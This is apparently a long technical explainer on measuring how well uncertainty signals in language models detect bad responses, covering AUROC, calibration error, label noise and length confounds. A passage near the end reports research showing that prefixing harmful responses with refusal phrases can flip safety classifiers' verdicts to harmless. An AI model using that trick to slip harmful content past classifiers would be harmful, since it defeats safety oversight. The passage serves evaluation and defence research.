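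The two most uncertain answers are wrong and the two least uncertain are right, so the signal is somewhat useful. But one wrong answer has an uncertainty of only 0.2. Researchers summarize such results with several statistics, which measure different things and can lead to different conclusions. All of them depend on the grader's marks being correct.

### AUROC

AUROC measures how often the signal puts a bad response above a good one. The four wrong and six right answers form 24 pairs. The wrong answers at 0.9 and 0.7 exceed all six right ones, the one at 0.4 exceeds four of them, and the one at 0.2 exceeds two. That makes 18 pairs in the correct order, so AUROC is 18/24 = 0.75. For $n_b$ bad and $n_g$ good responses with uncertainties $u$, the formula is

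$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_b\, n_g}\sum_{i \in \text{bad}}\ \sum_{j \in \text{good}} \Big(\mathbf{1}[u_i > u_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[u_i = u_j]\Big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Ties count as half.

The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". To draw the curve, an evaluator flags the most uncertain answer, then the top two, and so on, each time plotting the share of wrong answers flagged against the share of right answers flagged. The top five here include three of the four wrong answers and two of the six right ones. The area under the curve is again 0.75.

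An AUROC of 0.75 doesn't mean that the signal classifies 75% of the answers correctly, since classifying them would require a threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) points out that there is also no AUROC above which a signal becomes useful, because AUROC ignores how serious each kind of mistake is.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Measuring semantic entropy in bits instead of nats multiplies every score by 1.44 but leaves AUROC unchanged. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC for this reason, since a model's stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and agreement among a few samples can take only a few values.

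### Rank correlation for graded quality

Helpfulness usually comes in degrees. Suppose the grader gives full marks to the right answers with uncertainties 0.6, 0.25 and 0.1, and half marks to those with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15. Spearman's rank correlation replaces the uncertainties and the marks with their ranks, giving tied values their average rank, and computes the ordinary correlation between the ranks. It is −1 if quality always falls as uncertainty rises and 0 if there is no monotonic trend. In this example it is −0.40. Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, compares the number of response pairs that have the same order by uncertainty and by marks with the number that have opposite orders.

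AUROC needs two classes, so half marks have to count as either good or bad. AUROC is still 0.75 if they count as good, but falls to 14/21, or 0.67, if they count as bad, because the signal hardly distinguishes half marks from full marks. Vashurin and colleagues complain that researchers have chosen such cut-offs arbitrarily, which makes results from different papers hard to compare. A rank correlation avoids the cut-off, but they object that it doesn't measure how much an application would gain from using the signal.

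In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) score long answers by how many of their claims Wikipedia supports. AUROC needs each answer labelled as right or wrong, so they count a score below 0.5 as an error and also check other cut-offs. They use the full score for two other measures. Rank-calibration error tests whether expected quality falls consistently as uncertainty rises, without treating the uncertainty as a probability. The second measure is based on withholding responses.

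### The accuracy-rejection curve

An accuracy-rejection curve shows how accurate the remaining answers are when a system withholds the most uncertain ones. In the example, accuracy starts at 60%. Withholding one answer raises it to 67%, and withholding two raises it to 75%. The next two answers are right, so withholding them lowers accuracy to 67%. It reaches 80% when five answers remain.

The curve depends on how often the model is right to begin with, so a single summary number needs reference points. The prediction-rejection ratio compares the signal's curve with random withholding and with an oracle that removes the worst answers first:

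$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{area}_{\text{signal}} - \text{area}_{\text{random}}}{\text{area}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{area}_{\text{random}}}$$

Averaged over withholding zero to nine answers, accuracy is 76.1% for the signal, 60% for random withholding and 88.7% for the oracle. The signal therefore achieves 16.1 of the possible 28.7 percentage points of gain over random withholding, a PRR of about 0.56. Vashurin and colleagues report PRR in their benchmark. For graded quality, PRR can be computed using average quality in place of accuracy.

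Some papers instead plot the accuracy of answers above a minimum confidence as that minimum varies. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020), a study of image classifiers, advises against comparing models this way. Two models can have very different numbers of answers above the same confidence level, so the comparison depends on the scale of the scores as well as on how well they rank the answers.

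### Calibration error and the choice of bins

Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If confidence is one minus uncertainty, the ten answers have a mean confidence of 59%, and 60% of them are right. These averages are close, but a model could still be far too confident on some answers and too cautious on others.

Expected calibration error (ECE) looks for such gaps by sorting the $n$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence. It compares accuracy with mean confidence in each bin, then averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers:

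$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

When ten answers are split by confidence into two bins of five, the less confident half has a mean confidence of 38% and an accuracy of 40%, and the more confident half has 80% for both, so ECE is 0.01. The same ten answers give an ECE of 0.26 with five bins of two, and 0.37 with one answer per bin. A bin with one answer has an accuracy of either 0% or 100%, so even a perfectly calibrated confidence of 70% is off by 70 or 30 percentage points.

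More data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with 200 answers per run and the usual 15 bins of equal width. ECE should have been zero, but the estimates were systematically large. Using too few bins makes ECE too low, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within a bin. The best number of bins grows with the sample size.

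Bins with equal numbers of answers give less biased estimates than bins of equal width. They also suit language models better, because confidences often cluster near the top of the scale and leave many equal-width bins empty. Roelofs and colleagues suggest increasing the number of equal-count bins as long as accuracy doesn't fall from one bin to the next. In the example, five bins have accuracies of 0%, 100%, 50%, 50% and 100%, so the procedure would stop before reaching five. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) used this procedure for 30 open-weight models in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*. *V-ECE* (2026) avoids bins by training a classifier to predict correctness from the confidence scores. An ECE is hard to interpret without its binning rule and sample size.

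A signal that can't separate right answers from wrong ones can also have a perfect ECE. If the model reported 60% confidence in each of the ten answers, ECE would be zero and AUROC would be 0.5. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), is worse for the constant 60% (0.24) than for the original confidences (0.19). *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected score splits into a calibration term and a term that is smaller when the signal separates likely successes from likely failures.

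### Losing calibration while keeping the order

Now halve all ten uncertainties. The order stays the same, but the model appears much more confident:

| Statistic | Original | Halved |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy after withholding two answers | 75% | 75% |
| Mean confidence (accuracy is 60%) | 59% | 79.5% |
| ECE with two bins of five | 0.01 | 0.195 |
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.24 |

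If a model's confidence scores change but their ranking doesn't, a system that withholds the most uncertain fifth of answers will still withhold the same ones. But a user who reads "80% confident" may no longer be able to expect four in five such answers to be right. Scores can therefore lose calibration and still discriminate between good and bad answers, so a report of one property doesn't establish the other.

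Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it does not measure calibration, or how well confidence scores match actual accuracy. Their objection is fair if people or programs act on the scores themselves, but weaker if the system only needs a ranking. Calibration is also easier to repair than ranking. With labelled examples, an evaluator can fit a rising curve that maps scores to observed accuracy. This corrects the scale and keeps the order, but it cannot separate right from wrong answers that have the same score.

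*Pinocchio* (2026) trains a separate model to estimate whether a closed model's response is right. Rescaling the estimates with a single number, called a temperature, left AUROC unchanged and lowered ECE from 0.023 to 0.019. Changing the temperature at which a model generates tokens is different, because it changes which answers appear among the samples. Lamb and colleagues tuned that temperature for three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and both calibration and discrimination improved.

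### Calibration and discrimination across 80 models

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, measured calibration (ECE) and discrimination (AUROC) in 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 difficult multiple-choice questions. They used three signals: length-normalized token probability, a stated confidence from 0 to 100, and the hedging in each response as scored by a judge model. Across models, the rank correlation between ECE and AUROC was generally low, and for hedging it was close to zero. They computed ECE with ten bins and got similar results when each bin held the same number of answers, so the choice of bins probably doesn't explain the low correlations.

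These are some of the results for hedging:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.915 | 0.064 | 0.601 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning mode | 0.880 | 0.015 | 0.762 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.791 | 0.166 | 0.748 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.635 | 0.252 | 0.781 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.248 | 0.356 | 0.763 |

Phi-4-reasoning is much better calibrated than Qwen3-0.6B but much worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. When token probabilities were the signal, GPT-4.1 was also better calibrated than GPT-4.1-nano (ECE of 0.074 versus 0.214) but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.684 versus 0.698).

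Part of the explanation is that ECE depends heavily on accuracy. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its mean confidence minus its accuracy. Gemma-2b-it, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were right 15%, 42% and 78% of the time, and their stated confidence had ECEs of 0.77, 0.50 and 0.12. Accuracy and ECE add up to 0.92, 0.92 and 0.90, so the models probably all claimed about 90% confidence on average. If so, the differences in ECE mostly reflect how many questions each model got right.

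Ashukha and colleagues argue that two models' AUROCs for detecting their own errors are not directly comparable, because each model makes different mistakes. GPT-4.1-nano fails on questions that GPT-4.1 can answer, and those extra errors may be easier to detect. Tao and colleagues also dropped an average of 17% of responses because they couldn't extract an answer or a confidence, so the models were not all tested on the same questions. Among small models, the judge often rated responses that ignored the instructions as highly uncertain, and many of those responses were wrong. The AUROC of 0.763 for Qwen3-0.6B may therefore partly reflect failures to follow the format rather than expressed doubt.

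One of the paper's examples fails because its accuracy figure conflicts with the full results. The text describes Qwen3-235B in reasoning mode as a model with excellent uncertainty estimates and only moderate accuracy (67%), but the full results list its accuracy as 88%, among the highest in the study.

### When bad responses are rare

With only four wrong answers, each one has a large effect on AUROC. AUROC would have been 0.5 if the answer at 0.9 had scored 0.05, or 0.92 if the answer at 0.2 had scored 0.65. A tuned model may produce harmful responses so rarely that even a test with thousands of prompts contains only a few.

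Hanley and McNeil's approximation from 1982 gives the standard error of an AUROC of $A$:

$$\text{SE}^2 \approx \frac{A(1-A) + (n_b - 1)\left(\frac{A}{2-A} - A^2\right) + (n_g - 1)\left(\frac{2A^2}{1+A} - A^2\right)}{n_b\, n_g}$$

If AUROC is 0.75 in a test of 1,000 responses, the 95% interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.78 when 500 responses are bad, and from about 0.63 to 0.87 when only 20 are. Adding 9,000 good responses to the second test barely changes its interval, because the number of bad responses limits precision. With no bad responses, the estimate is 0/0, which *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) sets to 0.5 by convention. An evaluator who expects few failures should therefore plan the test around the number of bad responses rather than the total.

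The bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty without a formula. The evaluator repeatedly draws a new test set from the old one, with replacement, recomputes the statistic on each new set, and measures how much it varies. Agnimo and colleagues draw 1,000 sets. When they compare two signals, they use the same draws for both, so that an unusually easy set affects both equally. If a test includes several responses to each prompt, the evaluator should resample whole prompts, since responses to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

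When errors are rarer, a reviewer also has to read more answers to find them at the same AUROC. In the ten-answer example, a reviewer who starts with the most uncertain answers finds three of the four errors after reading five answers. If we replace each right answer with ten copies, AUROC is still 0.75, but the reviewer has to read 23 answers to find the same three errors.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) reflects this burden. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are bad, and recall is the share of bad responses that are flagged. A signal with no information has an AUPRC equal to the share of bad responses, so an AUPRC of 0.3 is poor if 40% of responses are bad and strong if 2% are. The medical guide warns against concluding that AUROC "overestimates" performance on rare events. AUROC and AUPRC measure different things, so a report on rare failures should include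 both, along with the number of bad responses.

### Across prompts, within a prompt and across models

A pooled AUROC compares answers both within and across questions. Suppose the ten answers are five samples for each of two questions, with the five highest uncertainties on a hard question and the five lowest on an easy one. Of the 24 pairs, 14 compare answers to different questions, and the signal orders 12 of them correctly. The other ten compare answers to the same question, and the signal orders only six of them correctly. The pooled value of 0.75 therefore comes largely from the higher uncertainties on the hard question.

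Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, give an extreme case. A model answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and its confidence is always 0.95 on easy questions and 0.05 on hard ones. This signal is perfectly calibrated, and its pooled AUROC is 0.95 when there are equal numbers of easy and hard questions. But it can't help choose between two answers to the same question, because both get the same confidence.

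They then tested the difference on nine instruction-tuned models, with 30 sampled solutions for each question from four reasoning benchmarks. Asking a model for a yes-or-no verdict on its solution gave the lowest calibration error after rescaling, 0.005, but identified the right one in only 52.2% of pairs of right and wrong solutions to the same question. P(True) had a higher calibration error, 0.030, but identified the right solution in 62.3% of pairs. When they weighted each solution's vote by its confidence, voting with ten solutions was as accurate as unweighted voting with about 18.6 solutions for P(True), and with about 11.1 for the yes-or-no verdict.

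The right comparison depends on how the signal will be used. A system that decides which users' questions to pass to a person has to compare responses across prompts, while one that chooses the best of several drafts has to compare responses to the same prompt. Semantic entropy can't help choose between drafts because it gives every response to a prompt the same score.

A third kind of claim is about how uncertainty differs across models or kinds of prompt. *Prompting the Unknown* (Zhang, Verma and colleagues, 2024) proves, under idealized assumptions, that the entropy of a model's responses falls as the prompt contains more relevant information or as the model improves. This trend can hold even if wrong answers are no more uncertain than right ones within each model and kind of prompt. It would help someone write better prompts or choose a model, but it doesn't show that they could use uncertainty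 to find the bad response in a batch.

Even for one model, a result from one set of prompts may not hold on another. Agnimo and colleagues ranked 46 signals by AUROC on four tasks for each of three small instruction-tuned models. Across models on the same task, the rankings agreed with an average Kendall's τ of 0.30 to 0.71, depending on the task. Across tasks for the same model, the average was only 0.09 to 0.13, so the best signal on one task was a poor guide to the best on another.

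## Labelling response quality and controlling for length

AUROC compares a signal with quality labels, and every affordable labelling method produces some wrong labels. Errors unrelated to the signal make it look weaker than it is. But if something such as response length influences both the labels and the signal, a useless signal can appear to track quality.

### How each label is made

Most tests of whether a response is true use questions with a known reference answer. The simplest way to compare a response with the reference is to look for shared words. ROUGE-L, a score designed for summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Recall is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the reference, and precision is the same length divided by the length of the response. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The evaluator picks a threshold,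 often 0.3 or 0.5, and marks any response that scores below it as wrong.

Suppose the reference is "Paris". The response "The capital of France is Paris" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/6, so its F1 is 0.29 and a threshold of 0.3 marks it wrong. If the reference is "1 October 1998", the response "1 October 1996" has an F1 of 0.67, so the same threshold marks it correct although the year is wrong.

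The main alternative to ROUGE-L is a judge model, which is given the question, the reference and the response and labels the response right or wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared both kinds of label with human judgements on 200 answers, chosen to include many on which the two labels disagreed. ROUGE-L and the judge each caught 96% of the answers that people considered wrong, but people agreed with only 40% of ROUGE-L's "wrong" labels, compared with 74% of the judge's. (The paper's discussion credits ROUGE with high precision, but its table contradicts this.) Both would probably do better on ordinary answers, where they disagree less often.

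The choice of label had a large effect on the results. For Mistral-7B-Instruct's answers to real Google queries, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.85 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.58 with the judge's labels. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell less, from 0.84 to 0.73. The paper reports the fall for perplexity as 45.9% because it divides by the lower figure. Relative to the higher figure, the fall is 31%. The study also counted refusals as wrong answers. Any truth label requires a choice about how to count them.

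A short program can check whether a response follows explicit instructions, such as a required number of paragraphs. The check is repeatable but literal. Nonsense passes if it has the required number of paragraphs, and a good response may fail because the program counts a heading as a paragraph. Some instructions set a word limit, so the label depends partly on length.

To label helpfulness, people or judge models rate a response or choose the better of two. A preference is weak evidence of absolute quality, since the better response may still be bad. Disagreement between people can also hide a judge's errors. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu et al., 2024) analysed a dataset in which five people judged whether one statement follows from another. It measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Over all items, people agreed with each other at 0.70 and Claude 3 Sonnet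 agreed with the human majority at 0.72, so the model looked as good as a person. On the 58% of items where all five people agreed, the model reached only 0.83. The same pattern appeared in preferences between chat responses.

The simplest way to label harm is a keyword test, which searches for refusal phrases and counts every response without one as harmful. It wrongly labels incoherent replies and refusals in unusual wording as harmful, and it labels a response harmless if it refuses in the first sentence and then gives the dangerous information. A safety classifier, a model trained on examples labelled harmful or harmless, labels a response by its content but misses many harmful responses. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, tested nine classifiers on a standard set of responses, and they caught between 62% and 81% of the harmful ones.

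### Random errors and shared errors

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) worked out how label errors affect AUROC. Let $t$ be the share of responses labelled good that really are good, $n$ the share of responses labelled bad that really are bad, and $A$ the AUROC that perfect labels would give.

Suppose first that, among responses of the same true quality, the errors are independent of the signal. AUROC compares pairs of one "good" and one "bad" response. If both labels are right, the signal orders the pair correctly with probability $A$. If both are wrong, the probability is $1-A$. If just one is wrong, the two responses have the same true quality, so the probability is one half. Weighting these cases by how often they occur gives

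$$\hat{A} = A\,t\,n + (1-A)(1-t)(1-n) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[t(1-n) + (1-t)n\big]$$

which simplifies to

$$\hat{A} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (t+n-1)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Random errors therefore pull every signal's AUROC toward 0.5 by the same factor. With enough data, the ranking of signals stays the same as long as $t+n$ is above 1. The paper's main text calls this estimate "noisy but unbiased", but the formula in its appendix shows that only the ranking is unbiased.

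Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give the measured AUROC as $A(1-2p)+p$ when labels flip at random with probability $p$. This matches the formula above when good and bad responses are equally common. In that case, flipping 5% of labels lowers an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.77. The loss is much larger when bad responses are rare. If 2% of responses are bad and 5% of labels flip, most "bad" labels are mistakes, $n$ is 0.28, and the same signal has a measured AUROC of 0.58. A weak result on rare harms may therefore be due to labelling errors.

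Errors that correlate with the signal can change the ranking. Imagine four equally large groups of answers: short and right, short and wrong, long and right, long and wrong. Length has no connection with truth, but the label accepts only answers that are both short and right. Now compare two signals, one that is just length and another that ignores length and has a true AUROC of 0.80:

| Signal | AUROC with true labels | AUROC with the biased label |
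|---|---|---|
| Length (short or long) | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Signal that ignores length | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The useless signal now scores higher than the good one, and collecting more answers would only make this wrong ranking look more certain. If the label favored long answers instead, a signal that rises with length would look worse than it is.

### How length distorts comparisons

To see whether this happens in practice, Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty signals on four question-answering datasets, using four instruction-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters. The models answered each question in one short sentence. The researchers changed only the response-quality label, using seven kinds, some at several thresholds.

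Four people each judged 450 answers from one of the models. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.83 to 0.86 between pairs of people, and 0.80 to 0.85 between the people and a prompted judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Labels based on ROUGE-L's F1 score agreed less well with the people, with a kappa of about 0.46 at a threshold of 0.1 and 0.20 at a threshold of 0.3. At 0.5, a common choice in earlier papers, kappa was 0, because a full sentence rarely scores well against a reference of one or two words.

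Length affected both uncertainty scores and some quality labels. Its rank correlation with the ROUGE-L label (threshold 0.3) was −0.6, but its correlation with the judge's label was about zero. The probability of the whole response had a correlation of −0.9 with length, so longer answers tended to look both uncertain and wrong under ROUGE-L. Length alone did about as well as real uncertainty signals under labels based on shared words or text embeddings, but performed worst under the judge-based labels.

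Probes can learn the same bias from their training labels. A probe trained on ROUGE-L labels had a correlation of −0.7 with length, while one trained on the judge's labels had a correlation of zero. An evaluator who trains and tests a probe with the same flawed labels could conclude that it detects errors when it actually detects length.

Labelling quality with a judge model doesn't make length irrelevant in every test, because length can itself predict quality. In Agnimo and colleagues' work on small instruction-tuned models, the rate of false claims on one dataset rose from 0.27 in the shortest fifth of a model's responses to 0.85 in the longest fifth, but they found no consistent relationship between length and how well the uncertainty signals worked. Sequence probability was informative at every length for one model, but near or below chance for two others.

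Length also tends to grow with difficulty when models write out their reasoning. *U-Space* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.686 for length alone on four sets of mathematics, science and trivia questions. That is almost equal to a supervised detector's 0.688 and only a point below a method that needs five passes through the model. The AUROC for length fell to 0.524 once length was controlled. In *UMAS* (2026), a study of systems in which several models work together, length alone averaged 0.663 over 20 settings and 0.560 among responses of similar length. A signal with an AUROC of 0.68 in such a test might therefore add no information beyond a word count.

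### Removing length from a signal

Dividing by length, as perplexity does, seems the obvious correction. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, show that it often overcorrects. They fitted straight lines to uncertainty and to quality as functions of response length, on normalized scales. These are the slopes for Llama 3.1 8B on three tasks:

| Task | Negative log-likelihood | Perplexity | Mean token entropy | Quality |
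|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation (WMT14) | 0.45 | −0.08 | −0.11 | −0.03 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.14 | −0.26 | −0.28 | 0.06 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.42 | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.28 |

Negative log-likelihood makes long responses look uncertain, while perplexity and mean token entropy make them look more certain. In mathematics, longer answers were less accurate, probably because harder problems need more steps. Perplexity and mean token entropy therefore indicated more certainty when answers were less accurate. Longer summaries were slightly better, perhaps because they covered more of the article.

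The paper treats translation quality as independent of length and reports that most of the slopes were not statistically significant. But its table shows significant slopes in 45 of 72 combinations of dataset, model and quality score. Most of these are small, so ignoring them in translation is a reasonable approximation.

The correction starts by fitting a line to uncertainty $u$ and length $T$ on a set of responses, which need no quality labels:

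$$\hat{u}(T) = \alpha T + \beta, \qquad u_{\text{corrected}} = u - \hat{u}(T)$$

The corrected score is the remainder, meaning how much more uncertain a response is than is typical for its length. Here is an example with five answers:

| Length in tokens | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| Negative log-likelihood | 9 | 13 | 14 | 17 | 22 |
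| Same, per token | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Predicted from length | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 21 |
| Remainder | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The fitted line is $\hat{u} = 0.3T + 6$. Negative log-likelihood has an AUROC of 0.67, the same as length alone, and dividing it by length lowers the AUROC to 0.5. Each answer here has about 6 nats of uncertainty whatever its length, perhaps from choosing how to begin, and dividing by length leaves more of this per token in short answers than in long ones. The remainder after subtracting the fitted line is higher for both wrong answers than for any right one, so its AUROC is 1. Real data are noisier, and an evaluator should fit the line on different responses from those in the test.

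When quality also varies with length, removing the whole trend throws away useful information. For summaries and mathematics, Vashurin and colleagues fit a second line, $\hat{q}(T) = \delta T + \gamma$, to labelled quality scores and compute

$$u_{\text{corrected}} = u - \hat{u}(T) - \hat{q}(T)$$

If longer answers are worse, $\hat{q}$ falls with length, so subtracting it makes longer answers score as more uncertain again. The two scores need comparable scales, or one trend will outweigh the other.

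With Llama 3.1 8B, correcting for length raised the prediction-rejection ratio of mean token entropy from 0.48 to 0.56 on German–English translation and from 0.34 to 0.40 on GSM8K, but lowered it from 0.36 to 0.35 on summaries. Sequence likelihood gained most in translation, with its ratio rising from 0.19 to 0.47 from Finnish to English, for example. A score based on the similarity of several samples depended less on length, and its ratio barely changed on average.

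All three models in the study were base models, so the slopes may differ after instruction tuning. A straight line may also fit poorly in conversations or long reasoning.

An evaluator who wants to flag bad responses should keep the part of the length trend that reflects quality, but one who wants to know whether a signal contains information beyond length should remove the whole trend.

### Hedging and refusal phrases

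Length isn't the only thing that labels and signals can share. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether judge models mark down answers that express doubt. The researchers had GPT-4o insert phrases of confidence or doubt into existing answers without changing their factual content, and people checked the edits. Each judge also saw the reference answer. These are the shares of GPT-4's correct answers that four judges accepted:

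| Judge | Plain answer | Hedged answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

Human graders were about as accurate on 100 plain answers (87.3%) as on the hedged versions (87.0%). The bias also affected preferences between responses. A Llama-3-70B judge chose the stronger of two GPT models in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after the researchers added expressions of doubt to the stronger model's responses.

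This bias inflates the measured performance of any signal based on hedging. Suppose a model's answers are all correct, and half of them contain a hedge. If GPT-4o judged them at the rates in the table, 78% of the answers it rejected would be hedged, compared with 44% of those it accepted. Hedging would then appear to detect errors with an AUROC of 0.67, even though every answer was correct. The judges date from 2024, and the bias varied widely among them, so the test would need to be repeated for any newer judge.

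Safety classifiers have a similar weakness with refusals. Feng and colleagues found that in one large dataset used to train such classifiers, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests were labelled "unharmful". In another, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labelled "harmful". A classifier can therefore learn that refusal wording means a response is safe, even when harmful content follows.

The researchers added refusal phrases to the start of harmful responses and left the rest unchanged. For the most affected classifier, at least one of three phrases changed the verdict from harmful to unharmful in 38% of all harmful responses. Unrelated control sentences did so in less than 1%. For two classifiers trained on data with more varied safe responses, the rate was only about 5%, close to their control rates. Smaller versions of a classifier were generally more vulnerable than larger ones.

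The classifier may count a response as harmless because it opens with a refusal or disclaimer, even if it then complies. If the refusal wording also lowers the uncertainty signal, as repeated refusals do for semantic entropy, low uncertainty will appear to predict harmlessness partly because the same wording skews both the label and the signal.

### Checks to run

An evaluator should first score length as an uncertainty signal, using the same responses, labels and statistic as for the real signals. If length alone does nearly as well, two tests can show what a real signal adds, and *UMAS* uses both. One is to divide the responses into four equally large groups by length, compute the signal's AUROC within each group, and average the results. The other is to predict correctness from length with a logistic regression, add the signal, and see how much AUROC rises. The signal proposed in *UMAS*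 added 5.6 percentage points on average, and the gain was significant in 14 of 20 settings.

Groups of long responses can be too small to support a conclusion. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) compares two detectors at different lengths. Only 31 responses remained in the longest tenth, and the AUROCs of 0.87 ± 0.08 and 0.80 ± 0.11 were too uncertain to show which detector was better. One detector was a separate judge model whose errors had a correlation of 0.17 with length, so judges can show length effects too.

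The next check is to repeat the test with labels from a second source that is likely to make different mistakes. For truth, this could be a judge from another developer or a dataset whose answers a program can verify. When Agnimo and colleagues changed judges, the new one marked fewer claims as false in some responses, but the results of their signal comparison stayed the same. Using the model under test as the judge is risky because its judging errors may correlate with its confidence when it generated the response.

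The evaluator should choose the labels before seeing the results, because the choice can make a signal look better. When Ielanskyi and colleagues picked the most favourable label for each signal, perplexity was among the top three signals in 44.4% of cases, up from 12.5% with their reference label. For answer length, the share rose from 31.2% to 56.2%.

One recommendation is to compute AUROC separately for several judges and prompts, then average the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a result could reach 0.04, and using four varied judges roughly halved it. Averaging reduces random variation but doesn't remove an error that all the judges share, such as a bias against hedging.

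Finding shared errors therefore requires people to check a sample by hand. The sample should cover responses labelled good and bad, with high and low uncertainty, and the graders should see neither the label nor the uncertainty signal. With 100 responses in a group and an error rate of 10%, the 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 16%, so small differences between groups could be due to chance.

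If the label's error rates are about the same at high and low uncertainty, the evaluator can undo the pull toward 0.5:

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{\hat{A} - \tfrac{1}{2}}{t + n - 1}$$

If hand-checking shows that 90% of "good" labels and 90% of "bad" labels are right, a measured AUROC of 0.70 becomes 0.75 after correcting for label errors. This correction doesn't apply if the error rates clearly differ. The evaluator then needs a better label, or can compute AUROC on the hand-checked responses alone, weighted to match the full test set, which gives a wider confidence interval.

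## Checking what instruction tuning has done to the signal

Even with sound labels and a control for length, a signal that works on a base model may fail on the assistant built from it, because tuning changes the probabilities behind most signals. Researchers have claimed that tuning may harm calibration, harm discrimination, or reduce the diversity of samples, which methods such as semantic entropy rely on. The evidence of harm to calibration is fairly consistent for multiple-choice questions. Discrimination often survives, and the loss of diversity ranges from negligible to severe depending on the model.

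### Why tuning sharpens probabilities

Supervised fine-tuning can make a model's distribution sharper, meaning that more of its probability moves onto a few options. Developers train on a fairly small set of example answers, often several times, and each pass raises the probability of those exact words.

Preference training adds to the effect. In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, the probability of a response is its fine-tuned probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled. The odds between two responses $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt are therefore

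$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

Suppose the fine-tuned model gives two answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the reward model scores the first answer 0.2 higher and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of the first answer grow by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$, and its probability rises to 0.92. The chance that ten samples all agree then rises from less than 1% to more than 40%. If the reward model instead scores the second answer 0.2 higher, that answer's probability rises to 0.83. A small difference in reward, which may have nothing to do with which answer is true, can therefore turn a nearly even split into a strong favourite.

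Sometimes a simple adjustment can undo the sharpening. Suppose the reward model tends to like whatever the fine-tuned model already finds likely, so that $r = c \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}$ for some positive constant $c$. Then

$$\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}^{\,1 + c/\beta}$$

Lowering the temperature has the same effect on a one-token answer, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. The temperature $T$ divides the model's scores before the softmax, which raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales. Raising the temperature would then restore the original distribution, but no single temperature can restore it if the reward also depends on tone or length.

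Developers also have a reason to train models to guess. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess never lowers the score.

### Early evidence on calibration

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues ran a quick test of an assistant trained with RLHF and found its probabilities very poorly calibrated. Setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. On a question with two options, that temperature turns a confidence of 97% into 80%. The adjustment doesn't change how two-option questions rank by confidence, so its success suggests that the probabilities had become too extreme without losing their information. Kadavath and colleagues cautioned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature can't fix.

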